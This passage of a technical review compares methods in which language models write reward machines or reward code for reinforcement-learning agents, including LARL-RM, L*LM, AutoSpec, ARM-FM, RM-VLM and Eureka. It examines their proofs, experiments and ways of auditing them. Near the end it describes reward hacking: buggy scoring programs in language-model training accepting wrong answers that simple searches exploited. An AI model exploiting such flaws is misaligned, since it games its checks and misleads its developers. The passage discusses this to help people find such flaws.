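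The language model receives the counterexample and writes a new DFA, which may reject the same trace. Running the new DFA on the stored traces would reveal this, but the published pseudocode passes the DFA to the next step without that check. According to the accompanying text, however, LARL-RM ignores a DFA that conflicts with the sample. When the budget runs out, the algorithm continues without advice.

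### Finding the smallest machine

Many machines can reproduce the same few traces. One could give every trace its own chain of states, but it would predict nothing about new traces. LARL-RM therefore looks for the machine with the fewest states, using a SAT solver, which is a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It starts with one state and adds another each time the solver finds no solution. The formula for $n$ states uses four types of variable:

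- $d_{p,l,q}$ is true if the machine moves from state $p$ to state $q$ on label $l$;
- $o_{p,l,r}$ is true if it gives reward $r$ on label $l$ in state $p$;
- $x_{\lambda,p}$ is true if it is in state $p$ after the labels $\lambda$;
- $y_{p,p'}$ is true if some trace takes the machine to $p$ and the DFA to $p'$.

Some constraints require exactly one next state and one reward for each state and label, so the solver can't return a malformed machine. Others require the machine to reproduce every trace in the sample. The advice adds the constraint that if $y_{p,p'}$ is true and label $l$ takes the DFA from $p'$ to a non-accepting state, then $o_{p,l,r}$ must be false for every positive $r$.

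The car task has five events and therefore 32 labels. For a machine with three states and two possible rewards, the formula needs $3 \times 3 \times 32 = 288$ transition variables and $3 \times 32 \times 2 = 192$ reward variables, plus the variables that track the traces and the DFA.

For example, suppose the task is to reach red and then blue, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The language model's advice is a DFA that accepts any trace with red followed later by blue.

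| Sample so far | Smallest machine without advice | Smallest machine with the DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | One state, never gives a reward | The same |
| "red, blue" earned 0, 1 | One state, gives 1 for any blue | Two states, gives 1 for blue only after red |
| Also "blue" earned 0 | Two states, but "blue, blue" may still earn 1 | No change |

Without advice, the algorithm learns that red matters only after the agent goes straight to blue and earns nothing. With the DFA, the solver can't choose the one-state machine, because that machine would reward a trace that the DFA rejects.

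But even a perfect DFA can't exclude every wrong machine, because it only rules out rewards and never requires them. For example, the solver might choose a machine in which a second visit to red undoes the first, so that "red, red, blue" wrongly earns no reward. The agent has to find that trace itself to expose the error.

### What the theorem promises

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that LARL-RM almost surely learns a machine equivalent to the true one, and an optimal policy, if each episode can last at least $m$ steps, where

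$$m = \max\big(2\,|\mathcal{M}|\,(|\mathcal{A}|+1)\,n,\;\; |\mathcal{M}|\,(|\mathcal{A}|+1)^2\big).$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of states in the environment, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of states in the true reward machine, and $n$ is the number of states in the largest DFA that the language model supplies. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. For an environment with 25 states, a reward machine with 3 and a DFA with 4, the two expressions are $2 \times 25 \times 4 \times 4 = 800$ and $25 \times 4^2 = 400$, so $m = 800$.

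Episodes have to be long enough to contain the shortest counterexample. Run side by side, the environment, the true machine and the DFA have at most 800 joint states. The factor of 2 records whether the last reward was positive, and the proof adds one state to the machine for rewards that it would never give. A trace of more than 800 steps must visit some joint state twice. If the trace contradicts the DFA, removing the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter trace that still contradicts it, so the shortest contradiction has at most 800 steps. The 400 comes from the same argument with the learned machine in place of the DFA.

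The rest of the proof shows that the corrections must end. The query budget limits the number of DFAs, and a trace eventually contradicts each incompatible one. After that, the true machine always fits both the sample and the advice, so the smallest machine that fits never has more states than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, and each counterexample permanently excludes the machine it contradicts. The process can't stop at a wrong machine, because a counterexample of at most $m$ steps would still turn up.

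Since language models make things up, Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues assume nothing about the quality of the DFAs and treat the model as an adversary that may always supply the worst one. The budget makes this harmless, because after enough bad DFAs the algorithm learns alone. But because the theorem also covers useless DFAs, it can't promise any benefit from good ones. Using a DFA even makes the theorem's requirement stricter. For example, one with 12 states would raise $m$ from 400 to 2,400. Only experiments support the claim that LARL-RM converges 30% faster.

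The theorem also doesn't limit the number of episodes, although Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues describe $m$ as an upper bound for convergence. The proof relies on the agent eventually trying every possible trajectory of $m$ steps. With the car's five actions, there are about $10^{559}$ action sequences of 800 steps. Most counterexamples are presumably much shorter, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to find them.

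If every sequence of labels were possible, the environment's size wouldn't matter, and 32 steps would be enough in this example. But many sequences are impossible in real environments. In DoorKey, the agent can't open the locked door without the key, so a DFA that requires the key first does no harm even if the true machine rewards only the goal. To allow for this, Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues add a model of which label sequences are possible in the environment to the solver's formula. They build that model from the environment's transitions, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't normally know.

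### The car that didn't have to pass J

In the second case study, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the DFA that wrongly sent the car through intersection J. The true machine gives a reward for reaching the destination, b, by any route, with a green light and no car or pedestrian in the way.

| What the car does | True reward | Original DFA | Corrected DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes J, then reaches b on a clear green | positive | accepts | accepts |
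| Reaches b on a clear green by another route | positive | rejects | accepts |
| Passes J, then reaches b on red | none | rejects | rejects |

The second row is the counterexample. LARL-RM added such a trace to the prompt, and the model returned a DFA that kept only the condition at b. This correction was relatively easy because a car exploring a small map will eventually take another route, and the right DFA is simpler than the wrong one.

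The paper is inconsistent about this case. It describes a DFA that requires a clear green at both b and J as equivalent to the true machine. But that DFA is stricter than the one the paper calls incompatible, so it is also incompatible by the paper's own definition.

In an appendix, Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues switched the correction off, so that the algorithm kept its original DFA after a counterexample. A compatible DFA still sped up learning, but with an incompatible one the agent could take longer to learn than with no advice. With the correction on, the agent learned faster than without advice even when the original DFA was incompatible. Each curve averages five runs, and both case studies use the same kind of small road map, so the results are evidence that the correction works but not that it works on larger tasks.

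### Biased and noisy traces

The traces an agent collects depend on the policy it has learned. A car that has learned to drive through J will mostly keep doing so, and it will discover that J is unnecessary only when an exploratory move takes it elsewhere. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains that traces from a policy that exploits a given machine concentrate on near-optimal paths and lack diversity, so a learner that relies on them can lose part of what the machine already covered. Its remedy is to add artificial traces generated from the existing machine. But those traces reflect what the machine already accepts, so if it wrongly requires J, they would presumably help to preserve the requirement.

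LARL-RM also needs the learned machine to match every stored reward exactly. If noise makes the trace "red, blue" earn 1.02 in one episode and 0.97 in another, no reward machine can match both. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points this out and adds that even when noisy traces don't contradict each other, the inferred machine tends to overfit the noise and become impractically large. The paper's baseline solution is to pause training at each counterexample, replay the trajectory enough times to estimate the average reward, and then infer the machine. The agent must therefore be able to repeat a trace on demand, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

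Wrong labels cause the same problem. If a detector misses the red object, the sample may contain "blue" with a reward of 1 next to a correct "blue" with a reward of 0. Then no machine of any size fits the sample, and LARL-RM never removes a trace from it. The vision-language model in RM-VLM misread an open window so often that such a contradiction would appear quickly with labels from camera images. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* samples several plausible versions of each trace, attaches a penalty to each, and passes them to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples and can leave an example unexplained by incurring its penalty.

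### Asking the model about one trace at a time

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a DFA by asking a teacher whether particular traces belong to the task and whether its current guess is correct. In L\*LM, a language model answers the questions about traces. It reasons first, then may reply only "yes", "no" or "unsure".

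The version that worked best replaces L\* itself with a SAT solver:

1. The solver finds two of the smallest DFAs that agree with all the labelled traces so far.
2. A program picks a trace that one of them accepts and the other rejects, and asks the language model about it.
3. A "yes" or "no" becomes a new labelled trace. After "unsure", the program moves on to another question.
4. When the query budget is used up, the solver returns the smallest DFA that agrees with the labels.

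This always produces a valid DFA, but the answers can be wrong. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo 30 questions about each of seven simple formal languages. The error rate ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. Every answer was wrong for two of the languages, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the models misunderstood those languages. Letting the models answer "unsure" reduced the errors by up to 10%.

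They therefore add demonstrations by an expert. Their example is a robot that must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. The person describing the task forgets a rule: a robot that gets wet must dry off before it recharges. In one demonstration, wind pushes the robot into water, and it then makes a detour to a drying tile. An algorithm called DISS scores each candidate DFA $D$ against a demonstration $\xi$:

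$$U(D,\xi) = -\log \Pr(\xi \mid D) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(D).$$

$\Pr(\xi \mid D)$ is the probability that an expert pursuing $D$ would behave as in the demonstration, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a larger automaton. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, an expert would be unlikely to take the detour, so $U$ is high. Adding the drying rule makes the DFA larger but the detour likely. DISS uses this to propose new labelled traces, such as "water, then recharge" as a failure, and the solver's next automaton must fit them.

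Without queries to the language model, DISS never matched the correct DFA's score within its iteration limit. More queries generally improved the score, and many runs found exactly the correct DFA. Even with all three rules in the prompt, DISS needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model far behind current ones, so a newer model might need less correction. In the 2024 version, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also report that prompting a model for a whole DFA gave seemingly random structure, a failure that is no longer typical.

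Here the expert's behaviour contradicts the model, so L\*LM needs no reward signal, but it does need an expert and a planner that can work out how an expert would act under each candidate DFA. Corrections could also come from judgements about which of two traces is better. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2025) combines these judgements with yes-or-no labels.

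### Revising a specification when training fails

Some methods start from a different kind of evidence, namely that the agent isn't learning the task. AutoSpec, from Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, applies this to logical specifications written by people. It turns a specification into a graph whose edges are small tasks of the form "get from this region to that one while staying in the safe area". If the agent learns a policy for an edge but succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples trajectories and tries four repairs in order:

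- shrink the target region to the part that the agent actually reaches, and remove places where it failed from the safe area;
- add a waypoint between the two regions;
- shrink the starting region to the places from which the agent succeeds;
- add another path through regions already in the graph.

AutoSpec keeps a repair only if the result of retraining on it exceeds the threshold. In one example with nine rooms, the agent has to go through a middle region that contains a trap. The original specification counts the trap as part of the region, so an agent can satisfy that stage and then get stuck. AutoSpec finds the starting points that lead to failure and removes them from the region.

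Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can therefore add detail to a specification without changing the goal, but it can't correct a wrong goal. It would not have removed the requirement to pass J, because a trajectory that skips J violates the original specification. LARL-RM can remove it because the environment's reward shows that the requirement is wrong.

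In work on reward code, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that in sparse, structured tasks it is better to debug a language model's shaping rewards than to try to get them right in one attempt. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues) criticises earlier systems for revising reward code using coarse signals such as the success rate, which reveal little about what went wrong. A reward machine can reveal somewhat more because its state records where the agent stopped. If the agent reaches u1 in every episode but never u2, the problem lies in the transition between them, the detector for that transition's event or the difficulty of that stage.

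### When the generated machine is the only reward

A success rate has to be measured independently of the reward being revised. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues use the generated machine to specify the agent's objective. If an agent trained on that machine's reward alone, LARL-RM's comparison of predicted and observed rewards would never find a counterexample, because the same machine would produce both.

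The only remaining evidence would be how well the agent learns. A flat learning curve shows that something is wrong, as it did with the badly scaled rewards in Meta-World, but the person who rescaled those rewards already knew what the robot arm was supposed to do.

A rising curve is weaker evidence. An agent would probably learn faster from the GeoGrid machine that was missing the line about triangles than from the correct machine, because ignoring triangles is easier than avoiding them. If an algorithm prompted the language model for a new machine whenever learning stalled, and kept whichever machine the agent mastered, it would tend to select machines that require less. AutoSpec's guarantee prevents this drift, but it also means that AutoSpec keeps every unnecessary requirement.

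ARM-FM's agents also receive the environment's own reward, so the machine can be checked against it. A compatibility test would still miss KeyCorridor's early finish. Every successful agent has already opened the red door when it gets the environment's reward, so the machine accepts its trace. Detecting the error would also require checking whether the environment gives its reward when the machine finishes.

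A missing event is harder to repair, even with a true reward. If the task forbids triangles but the vocabulary has no event for them, the trace "red, blue" can earn 1 in one episode and 0 in another. No machine fits both episodes if their traces are identical. If the traces differ in the number of empty steps, the solver may return a machine that counts those steps. Conflicting rewards for the same trace may mean that an event is missing, but noisy rewards can cause the same conflict, and a learner designed for noise would average the 1 and the 0.

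AutoSpec can partly get around this, since a waypoint is effectively a new event. But it builds its regions from numerical coordinates, so it could mark off a place where agents fail but couldn't identify triangles as the reason, especially if the triangles moved between episodes. A person or the language model has to propose the event and provide a detector for it. The stored traces then need new labels, which is possible only if the raw observations were kept.

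## How much faster agents learn with generated machines

The experiments on LARL-RM, ARM-FM and RM-VLM compare agents that use a reward machine with agents that don't, but the kinds of machine and the baselines differ between experiments.

| Method | Machine the agents trained on | Baselines | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARL-RM | A solver's, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's DFA as advice | The same algorithm without advice | 5 |
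| ARM-FM | GPT-4o's (open models' for XLand-MiniGrid) | Mostly agents with the environment's sparse reward, some with a curiosity bonus | 3 |
| RM-VLM | An expert's | Imitation, and rewards from a model that judges the whole task | 5 |

Only the ARM-FM agents learned directly from a machine that a language model wrote.

### A 30% speed-up on a small road map

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested LARL-RM on two versions of their driving task, one that sends the car through intersection J and one that allows any route. The baseline had no DFA from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it inferred the reward machine from the rewards alone. Agents with a DFA reached the optimal policy sooner in both versions, even when the first DFA was wrong and the algorithm had to prompt for another.

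Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues summarise this as a 30% speed-up. They don't say when they count an agent as converged or give a separate figure for each version. It's also unclear whether they mean 30% fewer episodes or a 30% faster pace, which would be 700 and about 770 episodes if the baseline needed 1,000.

The 30% also measures only how much the DFA shortens the search for the machine. An agent that had the right machine from the start wouldn't need this help. The paper doesn't compare its method with AdvisoRL, which takes the same kind of advice from a human expert, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's advice is as good as a person's.

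The speed-up depends on correcting the advice. Without re-prompting, an agent with an incompatible DFA could take longer to converge than one with no advice.

### DoorKey and three harder puzzles

For the MiniGrid puzzles, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a lookup table. They compared a DQN agent that had GPT-4o's machine with three baselines:

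- plain DQN, which gets only the environment's reward at the goal;
- DQN with ICM, a curiosity method that adds a reward for reaching situations the agent can't yet predict;
- ReAct, in which a language model reasons in writing and chooses the actions itself, without any training.

The DoorKey experiments used grids of increasing size, both with a fixed layout and with a new layout in every episode. The agent with the machine earned the most reward in every setting. ICM was a reasonable baseline, since it did better on DoorKey than two other curiosity methods tested.

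Performance levelled off at around 300,000 steps, and longer runs of 1 million and 10 million steps confirmed this. The figure is hard to interpret because the training settings list 10 million steps in total, with the share of random actions falling from 100% to 1% over the first 35% of training. On that schedule, the agent would still be acting at random more than 90% of the time at step 300,000 and could hardly solve DoorKey. Either the curves come from separate test episodes without random actions, or the shorter runs used a faster schedule. A faster schedule would have given plain DQN far fewer random steps in which to reach the goal by chance. In a run of 300,000 steps, random actions would fall to 1% by step 105,000, and the agent only starts learning at step 80,000.

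The gap was wider on BlockedUnlockPickup, UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor. The agent with the machine got close to the maximum reward on all three, and none of the baselines learned anything. The speed-up on these puzzles can't be calculated because the baselines' learning time is unknown.

In an appendix, Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tried a reward from CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. At each step, the agent got a higher reward the better the current image matched a description of the finished task. Agents made no progress on the tasks tested. The researchers suspect that CLIP is weak at spatial reasoning and unfamiliar with abstract grids. The result is little evidence of how a much stronger model, such as GPT-4o, which wrote the machines, would do in the same role.

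### Mining a diamond and moving a robot arm

In Craftium, the agent gets the environment's reward only when it mines the diamond. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly through small updates. Agents with the generated machine consistently learned to collect wood, stone, iron and diamond in turn, while PPO alone made minimal progress. This comparison is weaker than the one in MiniGrid because it has no baseline with a curiosity bonus.

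For the robot arm in Meta-World, the researchers trained agents for 15 million steps with SAC, an algorithm suited to continuous movements. The five tasks were to fit a nut on a peg, move a puck between bins, carry an object to a goal, put a puck on a shelf and push a box with a stick. On most tasks, agents with the machine succeeded more often than agents with only the sparse reward. On the shelf task, the agent with the machine reached a high success rate after the researchers tuned the training settings more carefully, but they don't mention tuning the baseline the same way.

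Adding a curiosity bonus to the machine's rewards improved results on most of the tasks. The machine gives no reward between "gripper near the object" and "object grasped", so the arm still has to discover how to grasp.

The Meta-World curves presumably also leave out the training that showed that the rewards in the machine's first version were badly scaled. If so, they make the method look more sample-efficient than it is.

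Three runs are enough to distinguish near-perfect scores from zero, as in the harder MiniGrid puzzles, but they are much less reliable for smaller differences, like some of those in Meta-World.

### Ten tasks at once and one unseen task

In the XLand-MiniGrid experiments, each agent trained on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tasks at once. The agents used Rainbow DQN, which combines several improvements to DQN, and trained for 5 million steps. Only the agent with both the machine's rewards and the embedded instructions still did well on ten tasks.

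Each larger set of tasks contains the smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't depend on a lucky choice of easier tasks. But if the 5 million steps were divided evenly, each task in the set of ten got only 500,000. Some of the other agents' difficulty with ten tasks probably comes from less practice on each task rather than confusion between tasks.

The embeddings may also help by identifying the agent's task. An agent given only the rewards observes a grid of objects but not which of the ten sets of rules applies. A test comparing the embeddings with plain numbers would therefore need to give the agent one number for the task and another for the machine's state.

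In the test on an unseen task, one of the new machine's instructions was to pick up a blue key and stand to the right of a blue pyramid. The agent solved the task without further training, so such transfer is possible, but one test doesn't show how often it works. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had already generated machines for 1,000 tasks, so they could have measured what share of unseen tasks the agent solves.

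### Twelve tasks with expert-written machines

Parac and Ardon trained most of their agents with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The learning algorithm was Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). They compared RM-VLM with three baselines that use no machine:

- behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions;
- Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a vision-language model estimates the progress of the whole task from shuffled frames, and the estimate becomes the reward;
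- success detection, in which a vision-language model judges whether the agent has completed the whole task.

The last two use Gemma-4-31B, the same model as RM-VLM, and get the full task description. The table shows average success rates over five runs. For the repeated task, it shows how many cycles the agent completed compared with an agent trained on true labels.

| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
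|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: the same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: six objects in colour order (Logic) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| GeoGrid: three colours, no triangles (Safety) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
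| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 3D room: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: six objects in colour order | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: three balls, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM did best on every task, and again on all four robot tasks when Parac and Ardon repeated them with Flow Q-Learning instead of IQL. However, the baselines are weak. The two that use a vision-language model beat plain imitation by at most 0.13, so their rewards evidently gave the agent little information about the task.

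The policies trained on expert-written events, machines and label probabilities, so the table isn't evidence about generated machines. Detection explains little of the drop in scores in the 3D room, because agents trained on true labels scored about the same there (0.58 on the task of avoiding boxes, for example).

The recorded episodes also contain much of the solution. In GeoGrid, the agent that recorded them followed one of the four tasks' machines and took the shortest path towards that machine's next step 70% of the time. The learner had to pick out the behaviour that suited its own task and improve on it, which is easier than discovering how to do the task.

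Parac and Ardon also trained agents from scratch in GeoGrid, using PPO for 10 million steps. RM-VLM matched Li and colleagues' method, which trains its event classifier on true labels, on all four tasks. They reported no such test in the robot scene, where the labels were much less reliable.

### Denser reward, memory and access to the simulator

In ARM-FM's single-task experiments, unlike the baseline, an agent with the machine gets intermediate rewards and its policy receives the current stage of the task. Both the rewards and the stage depend on code that can read the simulator's internal state.

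The intermediate rewards probably matter most. Suppose a task has three stages, and an untrained agent has a 5% chance of completing each one it reaches. It completes all three in about 1 of every 8,000 episodes. If each stage has its own reward, the agent gets the first one after about 20 episodes. Once it can reliably complete that stage, it gets the second after about 20 more, and the third after about 20 more once it has learned the second. Learning each stage also takes time, but the first rewards arrive after dozens of episodes instead of thousands. The learning curves for UnlockToUnlock fit this pattern, because the agent succeeded only after it had learned to earn the machine's rewards reliably.

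Parac and Ardon tested the effect of shaping rewards separately on the GeoGrid tasks. They gave all agents the same machine and the same information about its state, but gave only some of them shaping rewards between stages. The agents with shaping rewards learned faster.

The machine's state also serves as a memory, which helps in GeoGrid because one image doesn't show what the agent has already done. Parac and Ardon gave their baselines a recurrent network in both GeoGrid and the 3D room. Such a network carries information from one step to the next, but it has to learn which information to keep.

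Memory can't explain the results in the robot scene, because a camera image shows whether the drawer is open or the cube is inside it. For the cube task, the simplest machine should need only one transition, which fires when the cube is in the drawer. Agents with that kind of machine reached 0.84 even when they treated the labels as correct, while agents with success detection reached 0.02. The same model answered the questions in both cases, so asking about one event in each frame evidently gave a much better reward than asking about the whole task.

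It is harder to judge whether ARM-FM's access to the simulator is fair. Most rewards in simulated environments, including the reward of 1 at the goal, come from code that reads the internal state, so using such code during training isn't unfair in itself. But an ARM-FM agent also receives the machine's state as an input when it acts, and that state can depend on things outside the agent's view. The baselines don't receive this information. The problem is smaller in Meta-World, because the agent's input already includes the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues print the event code for the four MiniGrid puzzles but not for Craftium or Meta-World, so it isn't clear what the code for those two reads.

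RM-VLM's results in GeoGrid and the 3D room suggest that such access isn't essential when events are easy to see, though its agents had expert-written machines. A direct test for ARM-FM would be to give a baseline agent the same event labels as extra inputs, with only the sparse reward. If that agent still failed, the information in the labels couldn't explain the gain.

GPT-4o also contributes knowledge that the baselines don't have, such as the order of the materials in Craftium. This is an advantage of using a language model, but the model could supply the same knowledge in another form, such as ordinary reward code.

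### Comparisons with an expert's machine and with reward code

Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't name a baseline that uses an expert-written machine or generated reward code. Their appendix compares ARM-FM with other methods on features such as what the language model produces, but not on results. These methods include Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes and improves reward code.

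Comparing GPT-4o's machines with an expert's would show how much the agent loses when GPT-4o writes the machine. In MiniGrid, agents already reach near-perfect scores with generated machines, so an expert's machine could mainly help them learn faster. Meta-World leaves more room for improvement and comes with dense rewards written by people. Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced those with a sparse reward, so agents trained on the original rewards would have been an obvious additional baseline. *RDA* (Lee et al., 2026) makes this kind of comparison, treating the sparse reward as a lower bound on performance and the benchmark developers' dense reward as a strong baseline.

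Comparing generated machines with generated reward code would show whether the automaton itself helps or only the language model's knowledge of the task. Generated reward code is a strong baseline. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated control tasks. Text2Reward, a similar system that also uses human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. ARM-FM's agents only had to beat a sparse reward, which is a much weaker baseline.

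These systems might do worse on long tasks with many stages. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they treat the task as a whole, which makes the reward function complex and often requires human feedback or an extensive search. Its own method first splits the task into short subtasks. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, VLM-CaR, in which a model writes a reward function for each subtask from the first and last images of a mission and then tests it. Reward code written stage by stage would be the best control for ARM-FM, because it could use the same knowledge and simulator variables without giving the policy the state of an automaton.

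There is some evidence from medicine that structured rewards help. *medR* (2026) trains treatment policies on recorded clinical data and finds that rewards built from potential functions do better than reward code that language models write directly. GPT-5's code scored 0.73 for survival in sepsis but only 0.50 on a measure of competence, which suggests that the policy pursued survival through inefficient or unsafe treatment. But the potential functions aren't reward machines, and researchers designed their structure.

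A fair comparison would also give each method the same number of attempts. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that results vary so much between generated reward functions that the average one fails, so a method needs several runs to find a good one. A search that trains ten candidates for 1 million steps each has used 10 million steps before the final agent starts learning. ARM-FM's critic checks the machine as text, without training runs. If the first machine usually works, ARM-FM could save many steps that ordinary learning curves leave out. The comparison should also count any failed machines, such as the first one for Meta-World.

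A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains agents on a generated machine and compares it with either an expert's machine or generated reward code on the same tasks. The closest evidence comes from Parac and Ardon's tests of the machines themselves. When the language model had the expert's events, all 120 of its machines passed their equivalence test, so using generated machines should slow learning little on those 12 tasks. That reasoning doesn't extend to machines with events that the language model chose itself, because Parac and Ardon didn't test how well the vision-language model detects those events.

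## Whether a generated machine is easier to audit than generated reward code

Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that having a language model write an automaton can speed up learning and also produces something people can check. They describe the generated machines as "both interpretable and easily modifiable", and call a reward machine "inherently more structured and verifiable" than a monolithic reward function, which computes the whole reward in a single piece.

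Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite the journal paper on reward machines for the second statement. In that paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that programmers should make the reward function visible to the agent so that it can learn from fewer steps, and their argument doesn't concern human auditors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't test whether people find mistakes more easily in a machine than in reward code, but their appendix includes six generated machines that readers can audit.

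### Reward code since Eureka

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes the reward function as a program. The model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, and the system then searches for a good reward function:

1. The model writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with a separate fitness function, which measures success at the task.
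3. The best candidate, its score and a summary of its training go into the next prompt.
4. After the last round, the system returns the best candidate from any round.

*MLREF* (2026) lists the original settings as five rounds of 16 candidates, so one search trains 80 policies. The search is necessary because a first draft may not run, or may run but guide the policy poorly on the task.

Most later systems change one part of this loop. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that hasn't been peer-reviewed, reports that DrEureka also has the language model choose how much to vary the simulator's conditions, so that the policy transfers to a real robot. CARD gives the model feedback on its code or on recorded trajectories, which avoids training a new policy after every revision. *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps earlier candidates in a search tree. New methods,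 such as *R²E* (2026), were still appearing in October 2026. That month, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used a small Eureka-style search as a baseline, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote two candidates in each of two rounds.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues group Eureka with systems whose output is "typically limited to an opaque reward model". That description fits Motif, which trains a separate reward model on a language model's preferences, but Eureka's output is a program that a person can read. *EvoNav* (2026), which generates reward functions for robot navigation, makes the same claim for code that Creus Castanyer and colleagues make for machines, because code defines each component explicitly. *RDA* reproduces Eureka with a prompt that instructs the model to scale each component to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight, add the results and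 record the components by name. A person can then see which components the agent is collecting during training.

### What a program can check

To see where machines and code differ, take a made-up reward function for DoorKey that uses GPT-4o's events and reward values:

```
def reward(env):
    return (0.2 * has_key(env)
            + 0.3 * is_door_in_env_open(env)
            + 1.0 * at_goal(env))
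```

This function is shorter than the machine, but it has a flaw that is easy to miss. It gives each reward at every step on which the condition holds, while the machine gives it once, on a transition. An agent that stands still with the key in its hand and the door open gets 0.5 per step, which adds up to $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ in an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.99. Walking to the goal gives 1.5 and ends the episode, so the best policy never finishes. *RDA* prompts Eureka for a "large, one-time terminal reward", but here that reward would have to be about 50 to make finishing the better choice.

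A machine can have the same kind of fault, as the Meta-World loop shows. But a short program can find every loop with a positive total reward in a machine, because the machine has finitely many states and a fixed reward on each transition. No program can do this for every Python function.

| Check on a machine | How a program does it | Counterpart for reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared state | Compares the states in the transitions with the declared list | Yes: the interpreter or a linter (a program that checks code without running it) reports an undefined name |
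| Unreachable state | Follows transitions from the initial state | Partly: tests can show which branches never ran, but no program can settle this for all code |
| Reward on a transition that doesn't exist | Matches each reward line to a transition line | Partly: a linter can report a component that the function computes and never uses |
| Two events true at once, with no rule for which comes first | Lists the pairs of events that leave the same state | Not needed: Python runs its conditions in a fixed order, though the order may be wrong |
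| Loop with a positive total reward | Adds up the rewards around each loop | None in general: someone has to run tests or train a policy |

In a reward machine, two events that occur at the same time can trigger conflicting transitions, a fault that ordinary code doesn't have. How well a program can detect this fault depends on the machine's format. When transitions carry logical formulas, as in RM-VLM, a program can check every combination of events, and five events have only 32 combinations. When transitions carry single event names, as in ARM-FM, a program can only list suspicious pairs, because whether two events ever coincide depends on the environment.

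These checks also rely on the machine being simple. ARM-FM's formal definition allows the reward in each state to be any function of the environment's state and the action. If a model used that freedom, for example to reward the robot arm for every centimetre it moved towards an object, the reward around a loop would no longer be a fixed number. The machine would then contain reward code and have the same problems. For a task that is one smooth movement, an automaton adds almost nothing.

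Tests can replace some of the checks that reward code lacks. *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (Perez, Proux and colleagues, 2023) runs each generated function on placeholder inputs and passes any error message back to the language model, which repairs the function. In the paper's example, the function mixes data on the CPU with data on the GPU. The model then writes a functional test of whether the reward is positive or negative where it should be. These tests catch crashes and some wrong signs, but a model that has misunderstood the task may write the same misunderstanding into the functional test.

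*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the programs that score answers when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for faults. In the paper's experiments, realistic bugs made the scoring programs accept wrong answers in mathematics, tool use and coding, and simple search methods found and exploited those bugs. Fuzzing reward code for a robot would work in much the same way, but a run that finds no faults doesn't prove that the code has none.

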